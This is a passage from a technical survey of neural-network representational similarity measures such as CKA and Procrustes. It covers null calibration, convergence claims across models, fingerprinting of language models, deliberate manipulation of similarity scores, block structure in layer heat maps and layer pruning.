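Debiasing needs a separate derivation for each similarity measure. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proposes a procedure that works for any measure. It shuffles the pairing between the two sets of inputs and uses the resulting scores to estimate how high unrelated representations would score.

1. Compute the similarity score for the two representations as usual.
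2. Shuffle the rows of one representation, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as the other's, and recompute the score. Repeat this 200 to 500 times.
3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones, sort them, and take the value 95 per cent of the way up as the threshold τ. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 scores.
4. If the real score s is no higher than τ, report 0. Otherwise report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), so that a perfect score stays at 1.

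The rescaling matters because inflation also affects related representations. Suppose two representations consist of correlated Gaussian numbers whose true CKA is c. The derivation above then gives an ordinary score of about (p + nc)/(n + p). With 4,096 neurons, 200 inputs and a true CKA of 0.25, this is 0.965, compared with 0.953 for unrelated data. Subtracting the floor and rescaling recovers roughly 0.25. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations, calibrated and debiased CKA agreed closely.

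Calibration also corrects an error that debiasing does not. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. The maximum of a set of noisy scores tends to rise with the number of scores, so deeper models look more similar simply because they have more pairs of layers to compare. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers, record the maximum score for each shuffle, and use those maxima to set the threshold. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still gave inflated results.

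A calibrated score above zero shows only that the pairing of inputs matters. Two networks that process the same images or text can easily meet this standard, so a claimed mapping between the features of two models needs stricter null tests, which are covered later.

### Do large models converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when one model processes images and the other text. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores rise with capability. But more capable models also tend to be wider and deeper, and width and depth each raise uncalibrated scores.

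Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 1,024 images and their captions, using 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability. They also included measures of shared neighbors, which take the k inputs closest to a given input in each representation and average, over all inputs, the proportion that appear in both lists. For unrelated data with n inputs, the expected proportion is k/(n − 1), about 0.01 for ten neighbors here, regardless of the representations' width.

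| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 of the pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbors, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbors, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After calibration, the trend in shared neighbors was almost unchanged, while the trends in the measures that use all pairwise relations weakened or vanished. Calibrated CKA with a very narrow radial basis function kernel, which responds to exact distances between close inputs, showed no alignment. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly match in which inputs are neighbors but not in how far apart they are, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. Comparisons of video and language models gave a similar result, though only the larger video models showed a clear trend in shared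 neighbors.

This is good evidence that much of the reported global convergence came from model size. But all 204 pairs still scored significantly above their shuffled versions on both kinds of measure, so it doesn't show that vision and language models have nothing globally in common. Calibration weakened the increase in scores with capability, and it is unclear how much of that increase remains. Linear and debiased CKA target the same quantity, yet after calibration one has a correlation of 0.45 and the other of −0.01.

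Later work on language models seems to point the other way, with much stronger agreement globally than locally. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models using a version of RSA that can give more weight to pairs of nearby sentences. The average correlation between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from the web, but only about 0.10 in the smallest neighborhoods, which covered half a per cent of the sentences. The global figure is unlikely to be a width artifact, since Gröger and colleagues found that RSA, unlike CKA, stays near zero for unrelated data of any width.

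Wu and Khosla point out that their result concerns how much models agree at each scale, while Gröger and colleagues' concerns whether agreement grows with capability. The two studies also use different measures. Two models can share most of an input's neighbors but rank the distances among them differently, which would give a high neighbor score and a low local RSA. Some of the drop in local RSA may also be statistical, because nearby pairs span a narrow range of distances, and the same amount of disagreement lowers a correlation more when the range is narrow.

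The surviving trend also does not show that capability itself causes convergence. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* reports controlled experiments with a neighbor-based measure. Independently trained networks became more alike as their training data became less noisy. As the training set grew, however, alignment dipped near the point where the networks could only just fit their data. Networks that were more alike did not always generalize better.

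### Tracing stolen language models

The choice of null matters in model fingerprinting, which tries to determine whether one language model derives from another. One method, REEF, runs 200 test questions through both models, computes CKA between their activations, and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that the models are unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that 200 inputs are far too few for ordinary CKA. Two unrelated Gaussian representations 8,192 neurons wide scored 0.976, exactly the value predicted by p/(n + p), where p is the number of neurons and n the number of inputs. Debiasing reduced the score to 0.001.

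Debiasing helped much less with real models. Tang and colleagues applied REEF's procedure to the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven language models and counted the two versions of each model as related.

| Pairs of models | Mean ordinary CKA | Mean debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Unrelated | 0.718 | 0.646 |

If the two models in a pair have similar participation ratios, these averages imply a floor of about 0.2 for both rows. Random data of comparable width would give a floor of 0.9 or more, so the activations evidently vary along relatively few directions. Estimation bias therefore accounts for only about 0.07 of the 0.718 score between unrelated models.

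Most of the remaining similarity seems to be real, but it is not evidence that the models share an origin. In a separate comparison of seven pretrained models, Tang and colleagues found debiased scores from 0.61 to 0.80, averaging 0.69. When they replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46. The untrained networks were presumably similar because they processed the same questions with broadly similar architectures. Training raised the scores further, even though none of the models derived from another. Debiased scores for related and unrelated pairs also overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 against the base version of Qwen2.5-7b, a separately trained model.

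## Editing a representation in a known way

Comparing a representation with an edited copy of itself is a clearer test of CKA than comparing retrained networks. Nobody knows how much retrained networks share, but an experimenter who edits a representation knows what changed and can check whether it matters. CKA has failed such tests in opposite ways. In one experiment, its score hardly changed although the representation lost much of its useful information. In another, the score fell almost to zero although the classes stayed about as easy to separate. Both failures result from how CKA weights principal components.

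### Deleting the smallest components

Ding and colleagues took activations from BERT base, a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons each, and deleted their principal components, starting with the smallest. At each stage they trained a linear classifier on the remaining components to distinguish positive from negative sentences. With no components deleted from the last layer, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

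The measures use different scales, so Ding and colleagues needed a common yardstick. For each measure, they used its average distance between networks that differ only in random seed. They called a deletion detectable once it moved the representation further than that. The results for the last layer were:

| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Components left (of 768) | Classifier accuracy at that point |
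|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | about 346 | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 85% | about 115 | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | about 23 | 63% |

By the time CKA registered the damage, the classifier had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

PWCCA did best on the deletion test but failed the seed test on BERT described in the first section, where a change of seed outweighed any difference in depth. With CKA, layers had to be about three steps apart before the difference in depth outweighed a change of seed, and with Procrustes, four or five. CKA did worst on deletion, and Procrustes came between the other two on both tests.

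The distance between copies of a network trained from different random seeds also sets the threshold for detecting a deletion. CKA gives these copies a small distance, so its threshold is low, yet the distance exceeded it only after 97 per cent of the components were deleted.

### Why small components hardly count

The result follows from the formula in the first section, which expresses CKA as a sum over pairs of components. Suppose two representations each have one component with eigenvalue 10 and nine with eigenvalue 1. The large directions coincide, but the small directions of one representation have no overlap with those of the other.

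1. The shared direction adds 10 × 10 = 100 to the numerator. Every other pair adds nothing.
2. For each representation, the squared eigenvalues sum to 10² + 9 × 1² = 109.
3. CKA is therefore 100/109, or about 0.92.

Mean squared CCA weights all ten directions equally, so the one matching direction gives a score of 0.10. The nine mismatched directions account for 47 per cent of the variance but lower CKA by only 0.08.

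Procrustes distance treats the same case differently. With normalized representations, its square equals 2 − 2s, where s = ‖XᵀY‖∗ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖). This quantity s is itself a similarity score, known as normalized Bures similarity. In the example it equals the share of variance that the two representations have in common. Changing the eigenvalue of the shared direction shows how the three scores diverge:

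| Eigenvalue of the shared direction | Mean squared CCA | s (from Procrustes) | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

The same arithmetic applies when components are deleted. If only the m largest components remain, CKA with the original representation is √(Σᵢ≤ₘ λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²), while s is √(Σᵢ≤ₘ λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ). Deleting all nine small components from one of the representations above leaves CKA at 0.96 but lowers s to 0.73.

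In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) derived a related rule for replacing a single component with noise of equal variance. CKA then falls by λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ², and s by λₖ / Σᵢ λᵢ. Halving a component's variance therefore cuts its influence on CKA to roughly a quarter, but its influence on s only to roughly a half. The rule closely matched the scores that Cloos and colleagues computed on five sets of recordings from monkeys' brains.

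CKA is also insensitive to small changes of any kind, because it is a cosine, and a cosine is flat near its maximum of 1. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which uses CKA to measure how a language model's standing instructions alter its activations, includes a proof that the first-order effects of a small perturbation cancel. Halving a small perturbation therefore cuts its effect on CKA to about a quarter. Converting the cosine to an angle removes this flatness, and Cloos and colleagues found that the angular version responds more to small components. The conversion would make little difference to the deletion test, though, because CKA misses the deletions as a result of its weighting. The conversion keeps all scores in the same order, and the test depends mainly on whether one distance exceeds another.

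### Comparing distance with function

Ding and colleagues turned their two tests into larger benchmarks. For each, they collected many representations and chose the one with the highest accuracy on some task as a reference. They checked whether representations further from the reference also differed more in accuracy. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, where 1 means that ranking the representations by distance and by accuracy difference gives the same order.

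| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer, BERT | Matching questions to answers | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Seed and layer, BERT | Sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and layer, image classifier | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Seed and layer, image classifier | House numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Seed and deleted components, BERT | Sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
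| Fine-tuning seed, BERT | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, smaller BERT | Numerical reasoning | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed, image classifier | Corrupted photographs | 0.060 | 0.057 | – |

PWCCA has no scores for the image classifiers because their layers had more neurons than there were inputs.

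The first benchmark, on layer depth, extends the seed test, and CKA scored highest on it by a small margin. The deletion benchmark used ten BERT models, each in 14 versions with between 0 and 767 components removed. Within one network, CKA and Procrustes distances from the full representation both grow with every deletion, so the two measures would rank those versions identically. They can differ only in how much weight they give deletion relative to a change of seed, and CKA's lower score means that it gives deletion too little.

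The third benchmark used 100 copies of one pretrained BERT, each fine-tuned with a different seed to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed alike on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent on sentence pairs that share words but not meaning. Distances between the copies' representations, measured on ordinary sentences, still correlated with these differences in accuracy. Some of the sensitivity to seed that the seed test penalizes therefore reflects real differences in behavior.

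CKA's lower overall score on this benchmark came from particular layers. In the last layer its correlation was 0.192, compared with 0.465 for Procrustes and 0.574 for PWCCA, but in layers 6 and 7 it was slightly higher than both.

No measure did well on the remaining tasks, which Ding and colleagues offered as challenge sets. They suggested this might be because accuracy varied less between these models, or because differences in pretraining and fine-tuning are harder to account for together. Accuracy is also a crude target, since two models can get different questions wrong on the same test. The gaps between measures on these tasks are too small to justify preferring one.

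The average correlations across the language tasks were 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. Klabunde and colleagues summarize the study as showing that Procrustes and CKA track function better than CCA-based measures. That is true of the averages, but PWCCA did best on deletion and fine-tuning seeds. The case for Procrustes is that it was usually close to the best measure and rarely far behind.

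*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared trained models without editing them and also found little link between CKA and function. Across 28 pairs of vision models, the rank correlation between CKA and differences in probing accuracy was 0.03. One pair had a CKA of only 0.412 but almost equal accuracy. This pair alone isn't evidence against CKA, because different representations can support equal accuracy.

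### High scores without the relevant information

Cloos and colleagues started with random noise instead of deleting part of a real representation. They adjusted the noise step by step to raise its similarity score with recordings of brain activity. As the score rose, they checked how well a classifier could read task information from the artificial data.

One set of recordings came from monkeys that had to attend to either the color or the motion of dots on a screen. Cloos and colleagues optimized artificial data to maximize its CKA with these recordings. The score approached 1, but the artificial data still contained less information than the recordings about which feature the monkey was attending to. Linear regression without cross-validation had the same problem. The optimization captured the largest components of the recordings first, and under CKA it captured the smaller ones only at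 very high scores. Under Procrustes, it captured them much earlier.

Cloos and colleagues also optimized pairs of measures together to see which combinations of scores were possible. On these recordings, a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA score, but CKA could be high while the Procrustes score was much lower. There was no general threshold for a good score. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 might be good for one set of recordings, while another needed more than 0.8. These results show what is possible with a high score, but a trained network may be less likely than optimized noise to match the large components and miss the rest.

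Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, compared three image-classification networks, one trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, although the filters looked very different and simple classifiers trained on the layers' representations did not perform equally well. The high scores may still reflect similar geometry, since even random filters can preserve many of the distances between images, but they do not show that the networks learned the same features.

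### Moving a group of inputs

In their main result, Davari and colleagues changed a representation's geometry in a way that a classifier could ignore. Take a centered representation X. Leave a share ρ of the inputs in place, and move all the others a distance c in one direction v. Positions within each group stay exactly as they were. The theorem says that as c grows, linear CKA between the original and the edited copy approaches

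[ρ / (1 − ρ)] × [‖m‖² / E‖x‖²] × √γ.

Here m is the mean activation of the inputs that stayed in place, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the inputs' activations, and γ is the participation ratio from the previous section. Deriving the limit takes three steps.

1. Center the edited copy. Relative to the original, each unmoved input has now shifted by −(1 − ρ)c along v, and each moved input by ρc.
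2. Compute the table of inner products. The shifts contribute terms proportional to c², which outgrow everything else. Eventually the table records only which group each input belongs to.
3. Take the cosine between this table and the original one. It is high only if the original representation was already organized mainly around the same division.

The result does not depend on the direction v in which the inputs move. The move creates a dominant component that the original representation lacks, which is the reverse of the earlier worked example. If the two representations in that example had agreed on the nine small directions and differed on the large one, CKA would have been 9/109, or 0.08, while mean squared CCA would have been 0.90.

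Davari and colleagues first tried this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two adjacent 1,000-dimensional cubes, separated by a narrow gap, and then moved the second cube away. CKA dropped below 0.2 after a fairly small move, and the theorem gives a limit of about 0.11. CKA with a radial basis function kernel also dropped, except at the narrowest bandwidth, 0.2 times the median distance. That bandwidth had done worse than the wider ones at matching layers of retrained convolutional networks.

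The next test used Tiny-10, the small image classifier from the 2019 layer-matching test. Davari and colleagues took the network's representations of 10,000 training images at the last layer before the output and found the boundaries that best separate the ten classes. They then moved one class in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. CKA between the original and edited representations fell to almost zero, but a single linear classifier could still sort both with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

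Even one input can have this effect if it moves far enough. With 10,000 images and a participation ratio of 16, the theorem's limit for an image of average length is about 0.0004. But if the image moves in a direction along which the others barely vary, it must lie about 50 times further out than average before CKA falls to about 0.7. Davari and colleagues also found that a single image had to move relatively far. They connect this sensitivity to earlier findings that a few dominant inputs can produce large blocks in maps of layer similarity.

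They suggest using Procrustes alongside CKA, but it offers limited protection against this edit. As c grows, the Procrustes similarity s approaches √(ρ/(1 − ρ)) × ‖m‖ / √(E‖x‖²), which is about 0.06 for the two cubes, lower than CKA. In the single-image example, the image has to move about twice as far for Procrustes to fall to 0.7 as it does for CKA. Mean squared CCA would barely change when inputs outnumber neurons, because the move alters at most one of the p directions it averages over. Mean squared CCA therefore handles this edit best, although it is related to PWCCA, which did worst on retrained copies.

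### Training networks to produce chosen scores

Researchers often display the CKA scores between all pairs of layers in a network as a grid, or CKA map. Davari and colleagues chose target maps and trained networks to match them while also matching the original network's outputs. They reduced the weight on the map in the training objective whenever validation accuracy fell too far.

One target made the first and last layers as similar as possible, and another did the same for all layers. Both reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 only slightly. The researchers also got networks to produce similarity maps that resembled comical pictures. When they gave wide networks a thin network's map as a target, the distinctive pattern of the wide networks disappeared without a substantial loss of performance. The new maps persisted on medical scans of lymph nodes, which look nothing like the training photographs.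 On corrupted photographs, the average accuracy of the networks from the first experiments also stayed effectively the same.

Retraining changes the layers, so a new map could reflect a genuine change in their similarity. Davari and colleagues therefore plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers all scored as similar. Part of one class had moved far from everything else, although the training objective did not require this. CKA approaches 1 when the same images move far out in two layers, because both tables of inner products then reduce to the same division into two groups, but it falls when the images move in only one of the layers.

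*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) describes a simpler manipulation. The researchers inserted a linear layer into a trained image classifier. The layer initially passed activations through unchanged, and they then trained it to lower CKA between its input and output while preserving task performance. CKA fell below 0.7 with accuracy essentially unchanged. This was lower than the average CKA of 0.92 they found when they trained such layers to translate activations from one network into those of a separately trained one.

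Lowering CKA also does not reliably make models different. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained groups of models to have low CKA with one another, hoping that they would learn different features. Groups of image classifiers trained this way did substantially better than groups that differed only at random, but groups of language models did not.

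Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, and that some of these changes may not arise in many applications. Their experiments show that someone can manipulate the score, but don't measure how often ordinary training distorts it. The risk is greater when nobody knows how a model was made, as with many downloadable models. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* raises the possibility that a malicious user could evade detection based on representational similarity. This risk also applies to the fingerprinting methods in the previous section, where a low CKA counts as evidence that one language model does not derive from another.

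### When weighting by variance is right

A defender of CKA can reply that the size of a component carries information. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent, at least in linear networks, learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so a measure that ignores size would miss something that affects learning. On this view, CKA should change when a class moves far away, because the overall arrangement of the inputs has changed, even if a classifier can stay the same.

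Some evidence from language models supports this. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung et al., 2025) computed CKA between each layer and its neighbors in five instruction-tuned models. Low scores marked layers where the representation shifts sharply, and in most cases these shifts followed changes in the top three principal components. The researchers then fine-tuned the models further and tested each layer's importance by restoring its earlier version. Restoring layers with lower CKA tended to do more damage, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97. Depth alone could produce such a correlation if CKA and damage both change steadily through the network. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the base version of one model has the same architecture but showed almost no such relationship.

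Other evidence suggests that the amount of variance in a dimension is a poor guide to how much a network uses it. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* also reports a test in which a linear layer connecting two copies of Tiny-10 could pass on only 4, 8 or 16 dimensions. Dimensions chosen to preserve the most variance gave lower accuracy than dimensions learned from the task.

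The BERT deletion test offers some support for both sides. The smallest 55 per cent of components accounted for 5 percentage points of the classifier's accuracy, the next 30 per cent for another 5, and the next 12 per cent for 7. The largest 3 per cent alone gave the remaining 13 points above chance. Components carry overlapping information, so this division is approximate, but it implies that a large component contributed far more than a small one. The components that CKA almost ignores still accounted for more than half of the classifier's accuracy above chance. For this task, a good measure would weight components by size, but less steeply than CKA does. Procrustes is one such measure. Kornblith and colleagues also describe a form of CCA with a penalty that can be adjusted to move gradually from equal weighting to CKA's weighting.

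## Blocks and grids in heat maps of layer similarity

Researchers most often use CKA to compare all the layers of one network with each other. A network with L layers gives an L × L grid of scores, which they plot as a heat map. The diagonal is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself. If the representation changes steadily with depth, a bright band runs along the diagonal and fades on both sides. A bright square means that CKA scores a run of consecutive layers as nearly identical, and many researchers infer that those layers contribute little to the network's computation.

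### Patterns with a known cause

Kornblith and colleagues tested this inference by repeating the layers of a convolutional image classifier two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, but further repetition reduced it. In the heat map of the eightfold network, more than half of the layers closely resembled the last one. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The accuracy of these classifiers kept rising with depth in the shallower networks but stopped rising less than halfway through the eightfold network. CKA alone could not have established this plateau, because small components that carry information about the classes barely affect its score.

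Kornblith and colleagues also found a grid pattern that reflects the design of ResNet-62, a residual network. Its layers are grouped into small units, and a skip connection adds each unit's input to its output. Activations just after a skip connection resembled one another, but activations inside the units did not.

A short calculation shows why skip connections have this effect. Suppose each unit adds an update with a quarter of the original variance, in new directions of activation space and uncorrelated with the existing activations. Suppose each update also spreads its variance over components in the same proportions as the original. After four units, half of the variance is new, but the squared length of the table of inner products has grown only from 1 to 1 + 4 × (1/4)² = 1.25. CKA with the starting point is therefore 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Skip connections thus keep CKA high even when the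 units add a lot of new information. The same applies to language models, because every layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream.

### Block structure in large image classifiers

In 2020, Nguyen and colleagues found another pattern when they made residual networks wider or deeper. Small networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed only the grid. In large ones, a bright square covered many consecutive layers, mostly in the last two of the network's three stages. The researchers called this block structure. It also appeared in wide networks without skip connections, so the calculation above can't fully explain it. The researchers used a debiased estimator, so the block structure isn't an artifact of having few inputs either.

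Whether a block appears depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained the same architectures on fewer images, narrower and shallower networks developed blocks too.

Inside a block, a single principal component accounts for much of the variance, and it is nearly the same in every layer. Because CKA gives the largest components the most weight, this component alone can bring the score close to 1. Removing the first component before computing CKA nearly erased the blocks but hardly changed the heat maps of smaller networks.

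The layers in a block still applied nonlinear transformations, since their neurons switched on and off about as often as neurons elsewhere. But two checks suggested that the network could do without some of these layers. First, classifiers trained on successive layers gained little accuracy from one layer to the next inside the block. Second, Nguyen and colleagues deleted residual units one by one from the end of each stage, leaving the skip connections in place. Deleting units from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in networks with a block, unlike in networks without one. Among networks trained from different seeds, the loss of accuracy appeared to depend on how large and clear the block was.

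### A few inputs behind the block

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the shared component to a small group of images. Most test images had small values along this component, but a few had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. The same images had these large values throughout the block. In one copy of ResNet-164 they had blue backgrounds, and in a copy trained from another seed they had white ones. The researchers then made images filled with a single pixel's color. Plain blue images activated the first copy even more strongly than the original photographs did, while plain white images had much less effect. The second copy showed the opposite pattern.

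Leaving out the 10 per cent of images that dominated the component eliminated the block in all three copies examined. In one copy, leaving out 1 per cent was enough. A similar group of outlier images had appeared in the network that Davari and colleagues trained to make all its layers score as similar.

The finding also explains why layers inside a block don't match across seeds. The network trained from each seed has its own dominant images, so CKA correctly shows a difference, though that difference may be little more than background color. Two similar heat maps can therefore have different causes. Within one training run, the heat map of a ResNet-110 looked almost the same from epoch 20 to epoch 300, while the representations inside the block and the images that dominated them kept changing.

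Block structure is not necessary for good performance. Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty that applied whenever one component accounted for more than 20 per cent of a layer's variance. The block disappeared without any loss of accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy rose slightly. Randomly altering the colors of training images also weakened the block.

These results complicate the deletion test. Leaving out a tenth of the test images can make a solid block disappear, even though the network hasn't changed. The block may therefore be a sign of excess capacity, but it does not measure how much each layer contributes. A stricter test would delete layers from a network trained with the penalty. If that network tolerated deletion just as well, its redundancy would be missing from the heat map.

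### Heat maps of language models

Language models often have one large block in the middle. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, examined Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the first three layers formed one group, the last layer stood alone, and all the layers in between formed another group. The middle layers of the 2.8-billion-parameter model had little in common with those of any other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters, possibly because parts of its architecture differ from the family's pattern.

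Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed heat maps for 13 language models and counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8. Among these pairs, non-adjacent ones outnumbered adjacent ones by between 3.6 and 15.9 to 1, which they take as evidence that redundancy isn't confined to neighboring layers. Much of this ratio arises because models have more non-adjacent pairs to begin with. A model with L layers has (L − 2)/2 times as many non-adjacent pairs as adjacent ones, or 17 times as many when L is 36. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, 32 of the 35 adjacent pairs passed the threshold but only 114 of the 595 non-adjacent pairs did. In SmolLM3-3B, also with 36 layers, 555 of the 595 non-adjacent pairs passed, so almost the whole heat map is one block.

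The threshold of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Usama and Jung used ordinary CKA on 512 text samples. With 512 samples, two unrelated sets of random data as wide as the layers of Qwen2.5-7B (3,584 neurons) would score 0.875. Unrelated real activations would score lower, but without an estimate of their score, we can't tell whether 0.8 is high.

A block can also make scores between two models hard to interpret. Yenugula (2026), in *Wiring Beats Blending*, compared Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters. Both have 24 layers, so each layer has an obvious counterpart. CKA between counterparts averaged 0.88, but the heat map had a band in the middle where scores were close to the maximum. Yenugula therefore used a linear regression rather than CKA to support the claim that the models are similar. The regression explained 84 per cent of the smaller model's variance on held-out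 text.

### Outlier channels

Language models may have an equivalent of the dominant blue images. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes how a few neurons reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical. These values occur at a single token position and hardly change from one text to the next. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, only one or two components accounted for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance there, whereas it took hundreds in Llama-3-8B, whose activations peaked at 30 to 40.

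How much these outliers affect CKA depends on what counts as an input. If each token is a separate input, the few tokens with massive activations lie far from all the others, as the blue images did. Yenugula treated each token as an input, which may explain the saturated band. If each input is an average over a whole text, an outlier with the same value in every text disappears when CKA centers the columns. Usama and Jung used such averages, yet 81 per cent of non-adjacent layer pairs in Llama-3.1-8B still passed their threshold. So massive activations are probably not the only cause of blocks, and the residual stream probably contributes too.

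Many pruning methods use cosine similarity instead of CKA. They average the cosine between each token's activations in one layer and its activations in another, usually without centering them, so a constant outlier can dominate the result. If one neuron has the same value in both layers, and that value is three times the length of the rest of each activation vector, the cosine is 0.9 even when the rest is unrelated.

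*Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu, 2026) examined LLaDA-8B, which starts from masked text and fills it in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. By cosine similarity, its early layers were almost identical over ranges of more than 15 layers. Much of that similarity came from one neuron, or channel, with a persistently high activation at every token position. Setting the channel to zero in the calculation made the layers look more distinct, though they still resembled each other more than those of Llama-3.1-8B, which has a nearly identical architecture. Conzelmann and colleagues compare the channel to a constant bias. To the extent that it is constant, CKA would ignore it, so this result doesn't carry over directly to CKA heat maps.

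The channel that made the layers look redundant was essential to LLaDA. When Conzelmann and colleagues removed it, accuracy on a small set of grade-school math problems fell from 83 per cent to zero, and the model repeated single words. Removing the largest channel from Llama lowered accuracy by only 4 percentage points. Yet LLaDA's early layers could be pruned more heavily than its later ones. With half of all weights removed, LLaDA did 8.4 per cent better when more of them came from early layers than when more came from later layers, while Llama did 8.4 per cent worse. Conzelmann and colleagues conclude that similarity measures do not distinguish layers that do little from layers whose activations are dominated by a few strong directions.

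### Whether pruning confirms the blocks

If a block marks redundant layers, removing some of them should do little harm. Nguyen and colleagues found this in image classifiers. Pruning results from language models are much weaker evidence that blocks mark redundant layers, partly because pruning methods inspired by heat maps don't always use the maps to choose which layers to remove.

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Sliding Layer Merging Method for Efficient Depth-Wise Pruning in LLMs*, saw "patch-like" blocks in three language models and concluded that the middle layers were highly redundant. Their method prunes a model by merging neighboring layers. With 20 per cent pruning, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 66.8 to 61.9 per cent for Llama-2-7B and from 70.2 to 67.0 per cent for Llama-3-8B. With 35 per cent pruning, Llama-2-7B's average fell to 51.9 per cent, slightly below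 those of two rival methods. They used CKA as a guide to which layers to protect, namely the first two and the last. They decided how many of the other layers to merge by trying each merger and measuring the cosine similarity between the final activations of the new and original models. The results are therefore only weak evidence about whether the blocks identify redundant layers.

*The Structural Scalpel* (2025) also treats a bright region in the deep layers of Llama-2-7B as a sign of redundancy, and *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses similar regions in robot-control models to choose layers for removal. A convincing test of this inference needs a control such as random removal, which *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) includes as a baseline because it can be surprisingly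 competitive in large models.

For a more direct comparison, Usama and Jung grouped the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B into 14 clusters by similarity, kept one layer from each, and fine-tuned the resulting 14-layer model. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. The original model scored 6.67.

| How the 14 layers were selected | Perplexity before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
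|---|---|---|
| Clusters by cosine similarity | 288 | 35.01 |
| Clusters by CKA | 1,481 | 48.92 |
| Runs of neighboring layers, divided by CKA | 2,710 | 82.93 |
| Equal runs of neighboring layers | 56,191 | 99.63 |
| ShortGPT, which drops the layers that change their input least | 176,657 | 42.53 |

CKA evidently carries some useful information, since its clusters did much better than equal runs of layers. But clusters based on cosine similarity did better still, and after fine-tuning even ShortGPT beat the CKA clusters. These results come from one seed. However, in four of the 13 models, cosine similarity put about half of the layers into a single cluster, so Usama and Jung used CKA for those models.

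Their other results suggest that the layers in a cluster are not interchangeable. If they were, it wouldn't matter which one was kept. For Llama-3.1-8B, keeping the layer most similar to the rest of its cluster gave a perplexity of 449.88, while keeping the layer that changed its input most gave 35.25. Even the better choice left perplexity at more than five times the original 6.40, so the removed layers clearly contributed to the model's performance. The full method still beat ShortGPT on 12 of the 13 models, so similarity can help to choose which half of the layers to remove.

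Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much layers depend on one another. For each pair, they ran the later layer with and without the earlier one's output, and divided the change in the later layer's output by its normal size. Across seven language models, pairs with higher CKA tended to depend on each other less, which fits the idea that blocks contain redundant layers. But the calculation doesn't adjust for how much the earlier layer writes. A layer that writes little barely changes the representation, which tends to raise CKA, and removing its output barely changes the next layer's input, which tends to lower the measured dependence. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how much the earlier layer writes.

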